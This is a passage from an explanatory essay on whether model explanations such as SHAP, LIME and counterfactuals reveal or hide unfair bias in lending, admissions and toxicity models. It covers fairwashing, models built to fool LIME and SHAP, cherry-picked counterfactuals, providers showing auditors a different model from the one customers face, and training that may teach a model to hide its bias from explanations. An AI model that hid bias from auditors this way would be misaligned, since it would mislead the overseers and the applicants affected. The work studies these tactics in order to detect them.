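The SHAP values here explain the final score and treat the inputs as independent. Anyone who judged the two rules by the weight they give group membership would prefer the first, which rejects 60% of the qualified applicants in group B.

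*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated college admissions with a feature that was measured wrongly for one group. Models given group membership as an input largely corrected for the error, becoming slightly less accurate but no less fair, while models without it could not.

In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) predicted colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. Black participants had a slightly higher rate of cancer than white participants but were less likely to report a family history of it (5.9% against 8.4%), probably because their records and knowledge of relatives' illnesses were less complete. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% for white participants and made no difference for Black participants. A model that ignored race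 lowered its risk estimate equally for everyone without a reported history, so it underestimated the risk for Black participants.

Black people made up 66.1% of the half with the highest predicted risk when the model left out race, and 74.4% after the researchers added it. Being in that half is an advantage because doctors are more likely to screen people at high risk.

The adjustment made the risk estimates more accurate, but the model still flagged Black and white participants at different rates. Since 69.1% of all participants were Black, the shares imply that the model without race flagged roughly 48% of Black and 55% of white participants, and the model with race about 54% and 41%. The adjusted model looks slightly worse by the selection-rate ratio alone, and white participants are now the disadvantaged group. Whether it is fairer depends on whether one wants accurate risk estimates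 or equal flagging rates.

Open use of race has also done harm. A standard formula for estimating kidney function used to raise the result by about 16% for Black patients, on the conjecture that they had more muscle. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, this made their kidneys look healthier than they were and delayed diagnoses and eligibility for transplants. An explanation that listed race would have been accurate for both the cancer model and the kidney formula, so a reader would have needed evidence about patients' actual health to tell the helpful adjustment from the harmful one.

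### What a low weight can establish

Low weight on a protected attribute is neither sufficient for equal outcomes between groups, as the postcode bank shows, nor necessary, as the college that corrects its test scores shows. Deck and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

A low weight is relevant to whether the model uses race or sex directly. Direct use matters for disparate treatment, and to anyone who thinks a fair procedure must be blind to these attributes. If a sound calculation using the independent version of SHAP gives sex a clearly non-zero value, changing the recorded sex can change the model's output. People who think the procedure must be blind have good reason to object to that, whatever the outcomes for women as a group.

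Even on this narrower question, a zero weight may not settle the matter. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* says that one can argue there is disparate treatment when a model is trained on inputs that carry the same information as a protected attribute, though *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* considers proxies more obviously relevant to disparate impact. Ignoring race or sex is only one part of a fair procedure. Deck and colleagues cite an older list from research on organisations that also includes consistency, accuracy and the chance to have a mistake corrected, none of which a SHAP value for sex can measure.

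### Explaining the gap between groups

One reply is that researchers have been explaining single scores when, if the worry is about groups, they should explain differences between groups. Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020) took a first step in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*. They collected the SHAP values of the protected attribute for everyone and checked whether their average size was close to zero. They treated an average well above zero as a sign of unequal outcomes.

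They applied this to the COMPAS data. Since they could not inspect the real model, they trained an imitation of it that included race as an input. The average size of race's SHAP value was 0.05, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled race at random. This suggests that race helped to predict the scores in that dataset, but it does not show that Northpointe's formula used race. On the postcode bank, their test misses the problem if it uses the independent version, because group membership gets zero for every applicant. If it keeps correlations, group membership gets 0.15 or −0.15 for every applicant, and the test detects the problem.

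In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) divide the gap between two groups' average predictions among all the inputs. Their method amounts to averaging each input's SHAP values within each group and subtracting one group's average from the other's. The results add up to the full gap, which for the postcode bank is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

| Part of the gap due to | Inputs varied independently | Correlations kept |
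|---|---|---|
| Group membership | 0 | 0.3 |
| Postcode | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An explanation can give sex no weight even when a model's results still differ between men and women. Begley and colleagues showed this on census income data by retraining a model so that its output no longer depended on sex. The SHAP value of sex fell to zero, but the retrained model gave the same result as the original for more than 98% of people, and the gap between men and women shrank only from 0.193 to 0.184. The contributions of marital status and family relationship rose instead.

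But the total that exposes the problem is just one approval rate minus the other, so nobody needs SHAP to find it. SHAP also suggests where the gap comes from, which can help a developer decide what to change. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026), which extends the approach with tests of statistical significance, explains why it matters how each input affects each group. If income raises both groups' approval rates but helps men more, reducing its role narrows the gap by making both groups worse off, whereas women benefit when a developer reduces the role of an input that helps men and hurts women.

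The weight an explanation gives to other features can be hard to interpret. On the census income data, Begley and colleagues found that marital status contributed heavily to the gap between men and women. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues, using the same data with different models and methods, found by most of their measures that marital status penalised men. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) warns that when postcode and income are strongly correlated, one training run may produce a model that relies on postcode and the next a model that relies on income. An explanation of each model could be accurate, but an auditor who saw only one might draw the wrong conclusion about the lender's data.

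Mougan and colleagues propose a stricter standard called equal treatment. They take the SHAP values of all the inputs except the protected attribute and check whether another model can predict a person's group from those values. The postcode bank fails because a SHAP value of 0.5 for postcode indicates group 1 and a value of −0.5 indicates group 0. The standard can also reject a model with equal outcomes if the inputs contribute differently to the two groups' scores. In the college example, it rejects both rules because the test contributes less to group B's scores under either one, so it can't show that correcting the scores would help.

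### Can one change only a person's sex?

A more direct test is to change the applicant's recorded sex, leave the rest of the file alone and see whether the decision changes. The bank that uses postcodes would pass, since changing an applicant's group without changing her postcode doesn't affect its decision.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that this kind of test rests on a mistaken idea of what sex is. They discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. The gap vanished when researchers compared men and women within departments, because women more often applied to departments that were harder to get into. In a standard causal analysis, sex is one cause of admission and choice of department is another. Analysts estimate how changing an applicant's sex would affect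 admission if the department stayed the same, and they count only that effect as discrimination.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that this treats sex as a bodily trait that could stay the same while its social consequences changed. They imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This would be irrational and perhaps wrong, but not in the way that sex discrimination is wrong, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. If people with attached earlobes were regularly steered away from mathematics, belonging to that group would mean something different, and rejecting them would be more serious. On this view, the pattern of who applies to which department is part of what makes sex a social category, so an analysis that holds that pattern fixed leaves out what makes discrimination a special wrong.

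They argue that the distinction between direct and indirect effects of sex cannot settle whether a rule that burdens women is unjust. They do not conclude that every such rule is unjust, which would take a moral argument about which uses of these social patterns are wrong.

The objection limits the test but leaves it some use. In a model, sex is a column of data that software can change without philosophical difficulty, and if the decision changes as a result, the model has used that column. An unchanged decision is much harder to interpret. Suppose the woman whom the bank refused for her short length of employment had taken five years off to raise children. If the software changes "female" to "male" but keeps the gap in her work history, the bank refuses the imaginary man as well. It has treated the two files alike, but far fewer men than women have such a gap.

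## How well do honest explanations reveal a bias that is there?

Honest explanations can help an auditor confirm a bias she already suspects, if she picks a suitable method. They are much less reliable for discovering a bias nobody suspects. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers measured a model's bias separately, or built a fault into the model, and then checked whether explanations showed it.

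### Checking for a suspected bias

Software that filters hate speech sometimes judges a comment toxic partly because of the group it mentions. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested whether 16 variants of common explanation methods reveal this bias, using online comments that mentioned race, gender or religion. They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on labelled comments, and asked three small chat models, including Qwen3-4B, whether each comment was toxic.

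Wang and colleagues measured the bias without using explanations, by replacing the words for one group in each comment with words for another and recording how much the model's confidence in its verdict changed. If a model is 80% sure that a comment about Black people is toxic, but only 70% sure when the comment refers to white people instead, its "individual unfairness" on that comment is 10 percentage points. They then checked how much weight each explanation gave to the identity words, and how closely that weight correlated with the unfairness. The table gives some of their results for race, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

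| Explanation method | How it scores a word | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring direction | Removes the word and measures how far the prediction moves | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Attention | Uses the weight the model gives the word when combining words | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, total size | Measures how sensitive the prediction is to the numbers that represent the word | 0.50 | 0.32 |
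| Gradient, averaged | Averages the same sensitivities, so positive and negative ones can cancel out | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| KernelSHAP | Estimates SHAP values from a sample of word combinations | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The choice of method matters greatly. Occlusion did well on BERT, while KernelSHAP, a version of one of the best-known methods, did poorly on both models. Even the best correlation for Qwen3-4B, 0.32, is modest. But an auditor may only need to know which predictions to examine, and the explanations worked well for that. Wang and colleagues ranked 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions by the gradient weight on the identity words and flagged the top half. The average unfairness was 5.02 points in the flagged half and 0.09 in the other, so the flagged half contained about 98% of the total unfairness. Asking Qwen3-4B whether bias had influenced its answers worked much worse. It flagged only 86 of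 the 4,000 predictions, and those were less biased than the rest.

The methods with the highest fidelity were not the best at exposing bias. A common test of fidelity hides the words that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. On BERT, a method called DecompX scored 16.1 on this test and had a correlation with unfairness of 0.40, while occlusion without direction scored 0.8 and had a correlation of 0.66. Wang and colleagues point out that the fidelity test covers every word of a comment, while the search for bias concerns only a few. An explanation that describes the whole decision well can therefore still be a poor guide to the role of race.

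All these results depend on knowing which words to check. The list did not have to be complete, since five pronouns worked about as well for gender as a list of 222 words for each sex. But an auditor who has such a list and can run the model could swap the words herself, which is how the researchers measured the unfairness. The study also left out models that write out their reasoning before answering, because their predictions depended mostly on that reasoning rather than on the comment. Finally, a loan file may contain only proxies for a person's group, whereas a comment names the group it is about.

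### Choosing and training fairer models

Wang and colleagues tested whether explanations could help a company choose the fairest of several versions of a model to release. They compared seven versions of each older model and four of each chat model, most of them altered to reduce bias. They ranked the versions by the average weight that explanations gave to identity words in a few hundred comments, then checked this ranking against one based on individual unfairness on other comments.

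No explanation method consistently matched the simpler approach of swapping the words in the first set of comments and measuring the unfairness directly. For the chat models, the direct measurement ranked the versions perfectly. Wang and colleagues suspect that the changes made to reduce bias also change how explanations distribute weight, which would make the numbers comparable within one model but not between models. They recommend against using explanations to choose between models, especially since many of them take more computation than the direct test.

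Neither approach predicted differences in error rates between groups better than chance. A model can become fairer to individuals while becoming less fair between groups. When the researchers trained one version of BERT on extra copies of the comments with the identity words swapped, its average individual unfairness on race fell from 3.17 to 0.50 points, but the gap between the racial groups in the share of toxic comments it missed rose from 10 to 18 points. An explanation that correctly gave the identity words little weight would not have revealed the wider gap.

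Explanations were more useful during training. Wang and colleagues added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = prediction error + α × weight on identity words

The constant α sets how strongly training discourages the model from relying on those words. With one gradient-based method, the racial gap in missed toxic comments fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points for BERT, while accuracy dropped only from 79.0% to 78.0%. But the same method widened the accuracy gap from 1.6 to 3.3 points, even in the version tuned for equal accuracy across groups. Across all the methods, the most consistent benefit was a smaller gap in missed toxic comments.

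Such training could in principle teach a model to hide its bias from explanations instead of losing it. Attention-based explanations became much worse at detecting the bias that remained, particularly when the penalty used attention. Occlusion and most methods that use the total size of the gradient still worked. An auditor should therefore avoid checking a model with the same explanation method that its developer used to train it.

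### Finding a bias that nobody suspects

Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped that explanations would expose biases nobody had thought to test for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested something close to this, using X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted a false cue in the training images of one category, such as a hospital tag on every hand X-ray of a child before puberty. For other models, the cue was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The researchers counted a model as faulty only if adding the cue to new images changed its prediction to that category more than 85% of the time.

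They tested four methods that produce heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most. If a hand X-ray contained the tag, the heat maps for the faulty model usually highlighted it. Their similarity to an ideal map, which would highlight only the tag, was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the maps for sound models often highlighted the tag too. On the dog photographs, the simplest method scored 0.71 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for one that ignored it. The heat maps did not reliably reveal the blurred background, even though the researchers knew it was there.

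An auditor who does not suspect the hospital tag may look only at images without it. On those images, the maps from faulty and sound models were only weakly similar for three of the four methods, so the fault did have some effect on the maps. But an auditor usually has no sound model for comparison, and even with one, she could not tell from a difference between the maps that the tag was the cause.

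Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median answer for a faulty model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among people the researchers had warned about possible false cues, only one kind lowered the median to 2. This method scores how much a prediction depends on a concept, such as stripes, and works only if someone has already named the concept to test.

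This result makes the husky experiment look less general. Snow is easy to see, and many of the students had thought of it before they saw any explanation. Explanations can still help people discover a false cue. LIME exposed a classifier's reliance on message headers, which were visible in the text and obviously irrelevant to religion. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply to Adebayo and colleagues, also argues that some explanations may effectively detect unknown false cues, but it too relies on comparing models with and without the cue, which an auditor can rarely do.

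These experiments used images, so they can only suggest what would happen with loans. But a bank's rule about unbroken employment resembles the blurred background more than the snow. An auditor could read hundreds of explanations for applicants with steady jobs and notice nothing odd. To notice the bias, she would already have to suspect that the rule affects women differently, and compare women with men.

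### Fidelity can differ between groups

An explanation method may poorly describe how a model treats some groups even when its average fidelity is high. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022), using four datasets covering incomes, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. They trained two kinds of model on each dataset and checked how often the explanations' simplified models matched the trained model's answers.

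The largest gap appeared when LIME explained a neural network that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam. For the racial group with the least faithful explanations, fidelity was 21.4 percentage points below the average. On the income data, fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women. Most other gaps were much smaller, often below 3 points, and the group with the worst explanations was not always the minority. SHAP had no gap when it used every input, because its values always add up to the model's output. This guarantees a perfect score on this measure, however SHAP divides credit among the inputs.

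Balagopalan and colleagues also proved when such errors will hide unfairness. Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of men and 42% of women, and an auditor studies a simplified imitation of it. The imitation also approves 60% of men, but it approves 54% of women, because it makes more mistakes in their favour. The auditor would see a gap of 6 points when the real one is 18, and a selection-rate ratio of 0.90 instead of 0.70. In general,

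gap in the imitation − gap in the model = average error for men − average error for women

Here both sides equal −12 points. An error counts as positive if the imitation approves someone the model refuses and as negative in the opposite case, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. This means a big difference in fidelity between groups may hide very little of the model's bias. On the income data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but its average error differed by only 0.8 points. In the study's main results for LIME and two kinds of imitation model, the average error never differed between groups by more than about 5 points. A difference of that size could still matter in a close case, but it is far less alarming than the differences in fidelity.

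The researchers tried to narrow the gaps in fidelity by giving more weight to cases that LIME's simple models got wrong. This helped for three of the four neural networks but did not remove the gaps. They also simulated a law school whose admissions officer relied on explanations, and found that unequal fidelity led to less accurate decisions for one sex. They had to take their assumptions about how explanations influence people from studies of other tasks, so the simulation illustrates a risk but does not establish how large it is.

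*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a more recent survey, reports that LIME's results are especially unstable for minority groups when the data contains few people from those groups. It also reports that in credit scoring, advice to minority applicants about how to get approved went out of date more often.

### When methods give different reasons

An auditor who applies two explanation methods to the same decision may get conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had encountered this problem. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

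Such disagreement does not always mean that one method is wrong. For the simple loan score described earlier, LIME and SHAP both gave correct results that looked very different.

| Input | LIME weight | LIME rank | SHAP value | SHAP rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past default | −15 | 1 | +3 | 3 |
| Home ownership | +10 | 2 | −6 | 1 |
| Income (in thousands) | +0.5 | 3 | −5 | 2 |

LIME and SHAP give every input a different rank and a different sign. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, is −0.5. The two methods measure different things, since LIME describes the effect of changing an input, while SHAP compares the applicant with the average.

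Krishna and colleagues measured how often six explanation methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, disagreed on real data. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, although there were only seven inputs to rank. Disagreement was generally worse on German credit records, which have 20 inputs. It was worse still for a model that sorted news articles by topic, where most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. But on photographs divided into a few large patches, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90.

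Later studies found that explanations can differ between methods and between runs of the same method. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) reports that on German credit records, three versions of SHAP gave the same ten most important inputs, but LIME's list included only six of them. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that grouping ages into bands barely affected the ranking of inputs, and that rerunning LIME changed its ranking more.

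Two models can also reach the same decision for different reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used 20 datasets to compare pairs of models that agreed on a prediction. In 76.8% of the pairs, the models differed in at least one of their top three inputs, and in 8.0% they shared none of the three. If sex is among the top three for one model but not the other, an auditor will suspect only the first of bias, even though both explanations may be accurate.

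These rates cover all inputs together, so they do not show how often methods disagree about race or sex. Because methods can disagree, an auditor should decide what she wants to know before choosing one. If she tries several and reports whichever ranks race highest, she may accuse a fair model of bias. A lender may also make an unfair model look fair by reporting whichever method ranks race lowest. Krishna and colleagues found no agreed procedure for settling these disagreements. Most of the people they surveyed relied on rules of thumb, such as a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

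### True explanations that reveal little

Even a correct explanation of a decision about one person may give an auditor almost no information about how the model treats anyone else. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) proved this for several common methods, including SHAP and counterfactual explanations.

Their definition starts from what the reader already knows. Let F be the set of all models that she thinks the bank might be using. Once she learns an applicant's score, she can rule out every model in F that would have given a different score. The explanation may let her rule out more. Now pick a sample S of other people at random, and list every combination of scores that the remaining models could give them. The explanation is informative if

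Pr(the list for S is shorter after the explanation than before it) > 0

If it is uninformative, every combination of scores that was possible for those people before the explanation is still possible afterwards.

A bank might score people on income alone. An applicant who earns 40 thousand scores 40, and the bank correctly tells her that near her income, each extra thousand adds half a point. If she knows that the rule is a straight line, she can work out everyone's score. For example, someone who earns 60 thousand must score 50. But if the rule can bend arbitrarily sharply, it might rise at that rate only between 39.99 and 40.01 thousand. The explanation would still be true, but someone who earns 60 thousand could have any score.

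The argument for SHAP is similar but less obvious, because SHAP draws on the model's behaviour over a wider range of files. Günther and colleagues consider decision trees, which sort applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions. With no limit on the number of questions, a tree can single out each person in the sample and give them any score, while adjusting its scores elsewhere to keep the applicant's SHAP values the same. A tree limited to three questions per applicant has at most eight outcomes and cannot make so many exceptions, so the applicant's SHAP values do restrict how it can score other people.

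A counterfactual such as "with an income of 60, you would have been approved" shows the result for only that one hypothetical file. If the bank could also guarantee that no file closer to the applicant's own would succeed, the applicant would learn the result for all of those files, even with a complex model. But the search methods that banks can use in practice do not give that guarantee.

This result holds even if the provider is honest and the calculations are correct. It also holds for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more does not help. The remedy is to also know something about the model, such as a limit on how abruptly its scores can change. Günther and colleagues therefore later proposed explanation cards, which state how far an explanation remains valid.

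The definition is very strict, however, because it counts only what the reader can rule out with certainty. Suppose an explanation states that the bank refuses 95% of renters who earn less than 45 thousand. Most people would find that useful, but it is uninformative under the definition if the model can be arbitrarily complex, because everyone in a particular sample might belong to the other 5%. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that are only probable to future work. Their theorems also cover only tables of data, and the one about SHAP assumes inputs that vary continuously, as income does. As stated, it doesn't cover sex recorded as one of two values, though a similar argument may well apply.

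The theorems are therefore consistent with the favourable results on hate speech. Wang and colleagues found that particular trained models behaved regularly enough for some explanations to track their bias. Günther and colleagues show that explanations alone cannot establish that a model behaves this regularly, so an auditor needs to test for it or get a guarantee from the provider.

The limit also matters less when the question is about one person. A true counterfactual that changes only a refused woman's recorded sex is enough to show that sex affected the decision in her case. The auditor would still have to run other women's files through the model to find out whether sex affects their decisions too.

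## Can an unfair system be given an explanation that looks fair?

Researchers have made unfair systems look fair with several kinds of explanation, and a provider can often do this without saying anything false. So the argument's third premise, that the provider explains honestly, needs support from something other than the explanation itself.

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named the practice of using explanations to make unfair systems look fair. They showed, on census income records and the COMPAS data, that short lists of rules can match most of an unfair model's decisions and still look considerably fairer than the model. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that classified defendants by race alone and borrowers by gender alone, yet looked harmless in most LIME and SHAP explanations. LIME was easier to mislead than SHAP.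 Huang and Hooker report that, with Xin (2025), they altered an insurance pricing model so that its partial dependence plot looked neutral on drivers' age, while its predictions for real policyholders hardly changed.

These results show that an unfair system can be given an explanation that looks fair, but they don't measure how often this happens. If the provider controlled both the model and the explanation and had something to hide, a clean plot or SHAP table cannot establish that the model is fair. The provider may not even need such elaborate methods, because ordinary choices can be enough to make an unfair model look fair.

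### Misleading without a false statement

A lender can give an applicant one true counterfactual explanation and leave out a more revealing one. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical lender, Bob, who tells a refused applicant, Alice, that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and succeeds. Bob never tells her that she would also have got the loan if she had been a man. He had said he prefers explanations that change the fewest inputs, so by his own rule he should have given her that one, which changes only her gender.

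Hinns and colleagues call this cherry-picking and define it as follows. Let E(x) be the set of all counterfactuals that the provider's models and methods produce for applicant x. The provider has a rule that ranks them, with a fixed way of breaking ties. It has cherry-picked the explanation e if

rank(e) > 1

In words, the rule puts some other member of E(x) above the one the applicant received.

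An auditor sees only the rule the provider states, and the provider can choose that rule after looking at the list. In another example, a woman of 30 earns €25,000 in a temporary job, and any one of five changes to her file would get her approved. For the distances in the table, income and age are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a change of gender or job type counts as 1.

| Change to her file | Inputs changed | Distance |
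|---|---|---|
| Income €28,000, male | 2 | 1.04 |
| Income €26,000, permanent job, age 31 | 3 | 1.02 |
| Income €35,000, male, age 32 | 3 | 1.47 |
| Income €30,000, permanent job, age 35 | 3 | 1.50 |
| Income €30,000, male, permanent job, age 35 | 4 | 1.80 |

The best explanation mentions gender if the rule is to change the fewest inputs, but under a rule that minimises distance, the one about €26,000 and a permanent job is best by a margin of 0.02. Distance is a standard criterion, so a provider who wants to keep gender out of the letter can announce the distance rule and pass any check against it.

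The definition takes the ranking rule as given, whether or not the rule is a good one. A bank that had adopted the distance rule years earlier, for respectable reasons, would not have cherry-picked anything. But it would send this woman the same letter, and she would learn just as little about how her gender affected the decision.

Real data offers far more than five options. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) used an ordinary model and found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in the German credit records. The provider can also switch to another explanation method, since methods often disagree.

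The choice of comparison group can change the main reason for a refusal, and it can also make sex disappear from a SHAP explanation. Suppose a bank's scoring rule deducts 10 points from every woman, and half of its applicants are women. If the bank compares a refused woman with all applicants, SHAP attributes −10 × (1 − 0.5) = −5 points to her sex. If it compares her with other women, SHAP attributes −10 × (1 − 1) = 0 points to her sex. Both figures are correct. Bordt and colleagues show the same effect in an artificial dataset with two groups, where changing the comparison group moved almost all the attribution from one input to another.

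Finally, the provider chooses the model. Bordt and colleagues trained two models on the German credit records, with accuracies of 76% and 74%. For a typical person about whom both models made the same decision, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model worked for the other. On breast cancer data, one model had many counterfactuals that changed a single input, while another with a similarly low error rate had none. A bank can train a dozen comparable models and keep the one whose explanations look best, and every letter it sends will still describe that model accurately.

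If sex disappears from the explanations because the chosen model relies on it less, directly or through proxies, the bank has done what its critics want. But the letters would look the same if the model had only shifted its reliance from sex to a proxy such as work history.

### When the provider and the applicant want different things

Bordt and colleagues build these observations into a general argument. People ask for explanations so that they can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time, and all of these uses require the explanation to be true. When a company develops a skin cancer tool with the doctors who will use it, everyone involved wants the explanations to be true and helpful. But a bank that refuses a loan knows the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, so it has an interest in giving one that she cannot contest.

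An explanation from someone with opposed interests can still be useful if it can be checked. Courts, for example, hear witnesses with a stake in the outcome and can check their testimony against what happened. Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations of a complicated model can't be checked this way, because the model has no single true reason for a decision. LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals each pick out some property of the model, and nothing about the model makes one of those properties the right one to report. Bordt and colleagues compare the problem to clustering, or sorting data into groups, where nobody can prove that one of two sensible groupings is correct. So the bank can choose the explanation that suits it, and a judge or regulator has no standard by which to call it wrong.

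Bordt and colleagues argue that an outside examiner doesn't solve the problem. To check whether the bank's explanations reflect its model, she must be able to run the model on files of her choice. But then she can test the decisions themselves for discrimination and no longer needs the explanations. The researchers conclude that in disputes such explanations are either trivial or harmful.

The argument is convincing about weights but less so about counterfactuals. An explanation can give a woman's sex a weight of −5 points or 0, depending on the comparison group chosen. Once the bank's model is fixed, there is only one answer to whether it would have approved her file with "male" in place of "female". The bank can leave that answer out of its letter, but it cannot claim that another is equally good. This suggests asking providers specific questions instead of asking for a general explanation.

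The claim that explanations become useless once an examiner can run the model is also too strong. In the hate speech experiments by Wang and colleagues, explanations picked out the half of the predictions that contained nearly all the unfairness, which would save an examiner a lot of work. Bordt and colleagues allow that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation methods, but they want her to design the tests rather than the provider. Their objection is to letting the interested party choose, and that objection holds up well.

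The conflict of interest is another reason why an explanation is better evidence of discrimination than of its absence. A bank has no motive to claim falsely that it relied on sex, but any bank, fair or unfair, would be glad to send a letter that doesn't mention it. An admission could still be mistaken. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) note in *SoK*, a survey of work on fairness, interpretability and privacy, that explanations can make a fair model wrongly appear to rely on sensitive inputs.

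### What an auditor can establish

How much an auditor can find out depends on her level of access. Hinns and colleagues examine three levels, and the results are discouraging even at the highest.

She can establish very little from the explanations alone, such as letters that refused applicants have pooled or a journalist has collected. Hinns and colleagues prove that if the provider could have used any model and any method, nobody can tell from the letters whether it passed over a better explanation. The exception is when the provider has said that its model is simple, because the letters may contradict that claim. Suppose they imply that the bank approves men only with incomes above €50,000 and women only with incomes below it. No rule that just adds up points for gender and income can do that, because income would have to raise the score for men and lower it for women. Many banks use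 simple scorecards, so the check has some practical value, but Hinns and colleagues point out that banks do this by custom and are not legally required to.

With partial access, the auditor might have the provider's code but not the random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a program's random choices. She could then check whether the provider's counterfactuals are poorer than they should be. A provider that excludes changes to sex or marital status searches a smaller set of possible counterfactuals, so the ones it finds might be worse, for example because they change more inputs than necessary.

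Hinns and colleagues tested this on the census income data. They generated counterfactuals for the same 500 people, once allowing changes to every input and once barring changes to the sensitive ones, and varied the random seeds to get 100 pairs of runs. In 25 of the pairs, the run with barred inputs changed fewer inputs on average, so an auditor who suspected the run with more changes would have picked the wrong one. This can happen because the search stops at the first change that works, and barring some inputs can lead it by chance to a counterfactual with fewer changes.

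An auditor with full access has the model, the code, the seeds and the stated ranking rule, and can rerun everything. In one test, the provider claimed to minimise distance while secretly avoiding changes to sex, relationship and marital status. Ten cases were enough to show that some of its explanations were not the best by its own rule. When the provider instead claimed to change as few inputs as possible, the same ten cases did not expose the deception, but 8 of the first 100 did. If 8% of cases are revealing, a random sample of ten will miss all of them 43% of the time, and a random sample of 50 less than 2% of the time. Small audits are therefore a poor safeguard, though checking more cases fixes this part of the problem fairly easily.

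A larger sample cannot reveal what the provider left out of its account. The auditor can confirm that the stated procedure produces the reported explanations, but she cannot rule out that the provider tried twenty procedures and disclosed only the most flattering. Hinns and colleagues therefore put more hope in removing choices beforehand than in catching abuses afterwards. A provider could declare its seeds and search limits in advance, and an industry, such as banking, could agree on one ranking rule. A shared rule would stop providers from choosing whichever rule suits them, but it would not guarantee that gender ever appears in an explanation. If the industry agreed to rank by distance, providers would still tell the woman in the table about €26,000 and a permanent job.

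All these checks also assume that the auditor is testing the model that decides about real applicants. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) consider a provider that gives auditors a well-behaved model and uses another for its customers. They prove that an auditor who relies only on the access the provider grants cannot detect the switch, however many queries she makes, if the model she is shown passes the fairness test. She needs a second source that the provider does not control, such as the decisions that ordinary users receive.

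The second source can be imperfect. In their experiment on the census income data, the auditor had to guess people's gender from their names, which worked 94.2% of the time, so even an honest provider would produce some mismatches between the two sources. If p is the accuracy of the match and γ is the share of answers that the provider has altered, then

share of mismatches = γ × p + (1 − γ) × (1 − p)

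An honest provider (γ = 0) would show mismatches in 5.8% of checks, or about 7 out of 127. If it had altered 5% of its answers, the auditor should expect about 13. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report that 127 such checks, out of 750 queries in total, gave a 70% chance of detecting the manipulation. The auditor must get her estimate of p from an independent source, such as a census, because a provider that could influence the estimate could pass off its alterations as noise.

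### Tests of the explanation itself

Some researchers have looked for tests that distinguish misleading explanations from accurate ones. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) starts with Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that perform about equally well, possibly for different reasons. A good explanation should show how the models in a set differ.

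Some common ways of scoring explanations don't test whether the explanation shows how heavily a model relies on each input. They compare the explanation with a supposedly correct one and check only whether the inputs appear in the same order and with the same signs. The same explanation would therefore get a perfect score for a model that gives two inputs weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and for one that gives them 0.5 and 0.3, although the first model relies more heavily on one input.

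A test called AXE measures how well the inputs that an explanation ranks highest predict the model's decisions. For each applicant, it finds real people who resemble her on those inputs and uses the model's decisions about them to predict its decision about her. The score is the share of correct predictions. If the model decided by sex but the explanation ranks loan size highest, people with similar loans will have received different decisions, and the score will be low.

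Rawal and colleagues recreated the models of Slack and colleagues in ten set-ups, using data on credit, defendants and crime rates. The AXE measure rated the correct explanation higher than the misleading one in all ten, with scores of at least 0.95 for correct explanations and at most 0.77 for misleading ones. Two older measures, based on how much the prediction changes when inputs are altered, did worse. One failed in three of the set-ups and the other in seven.

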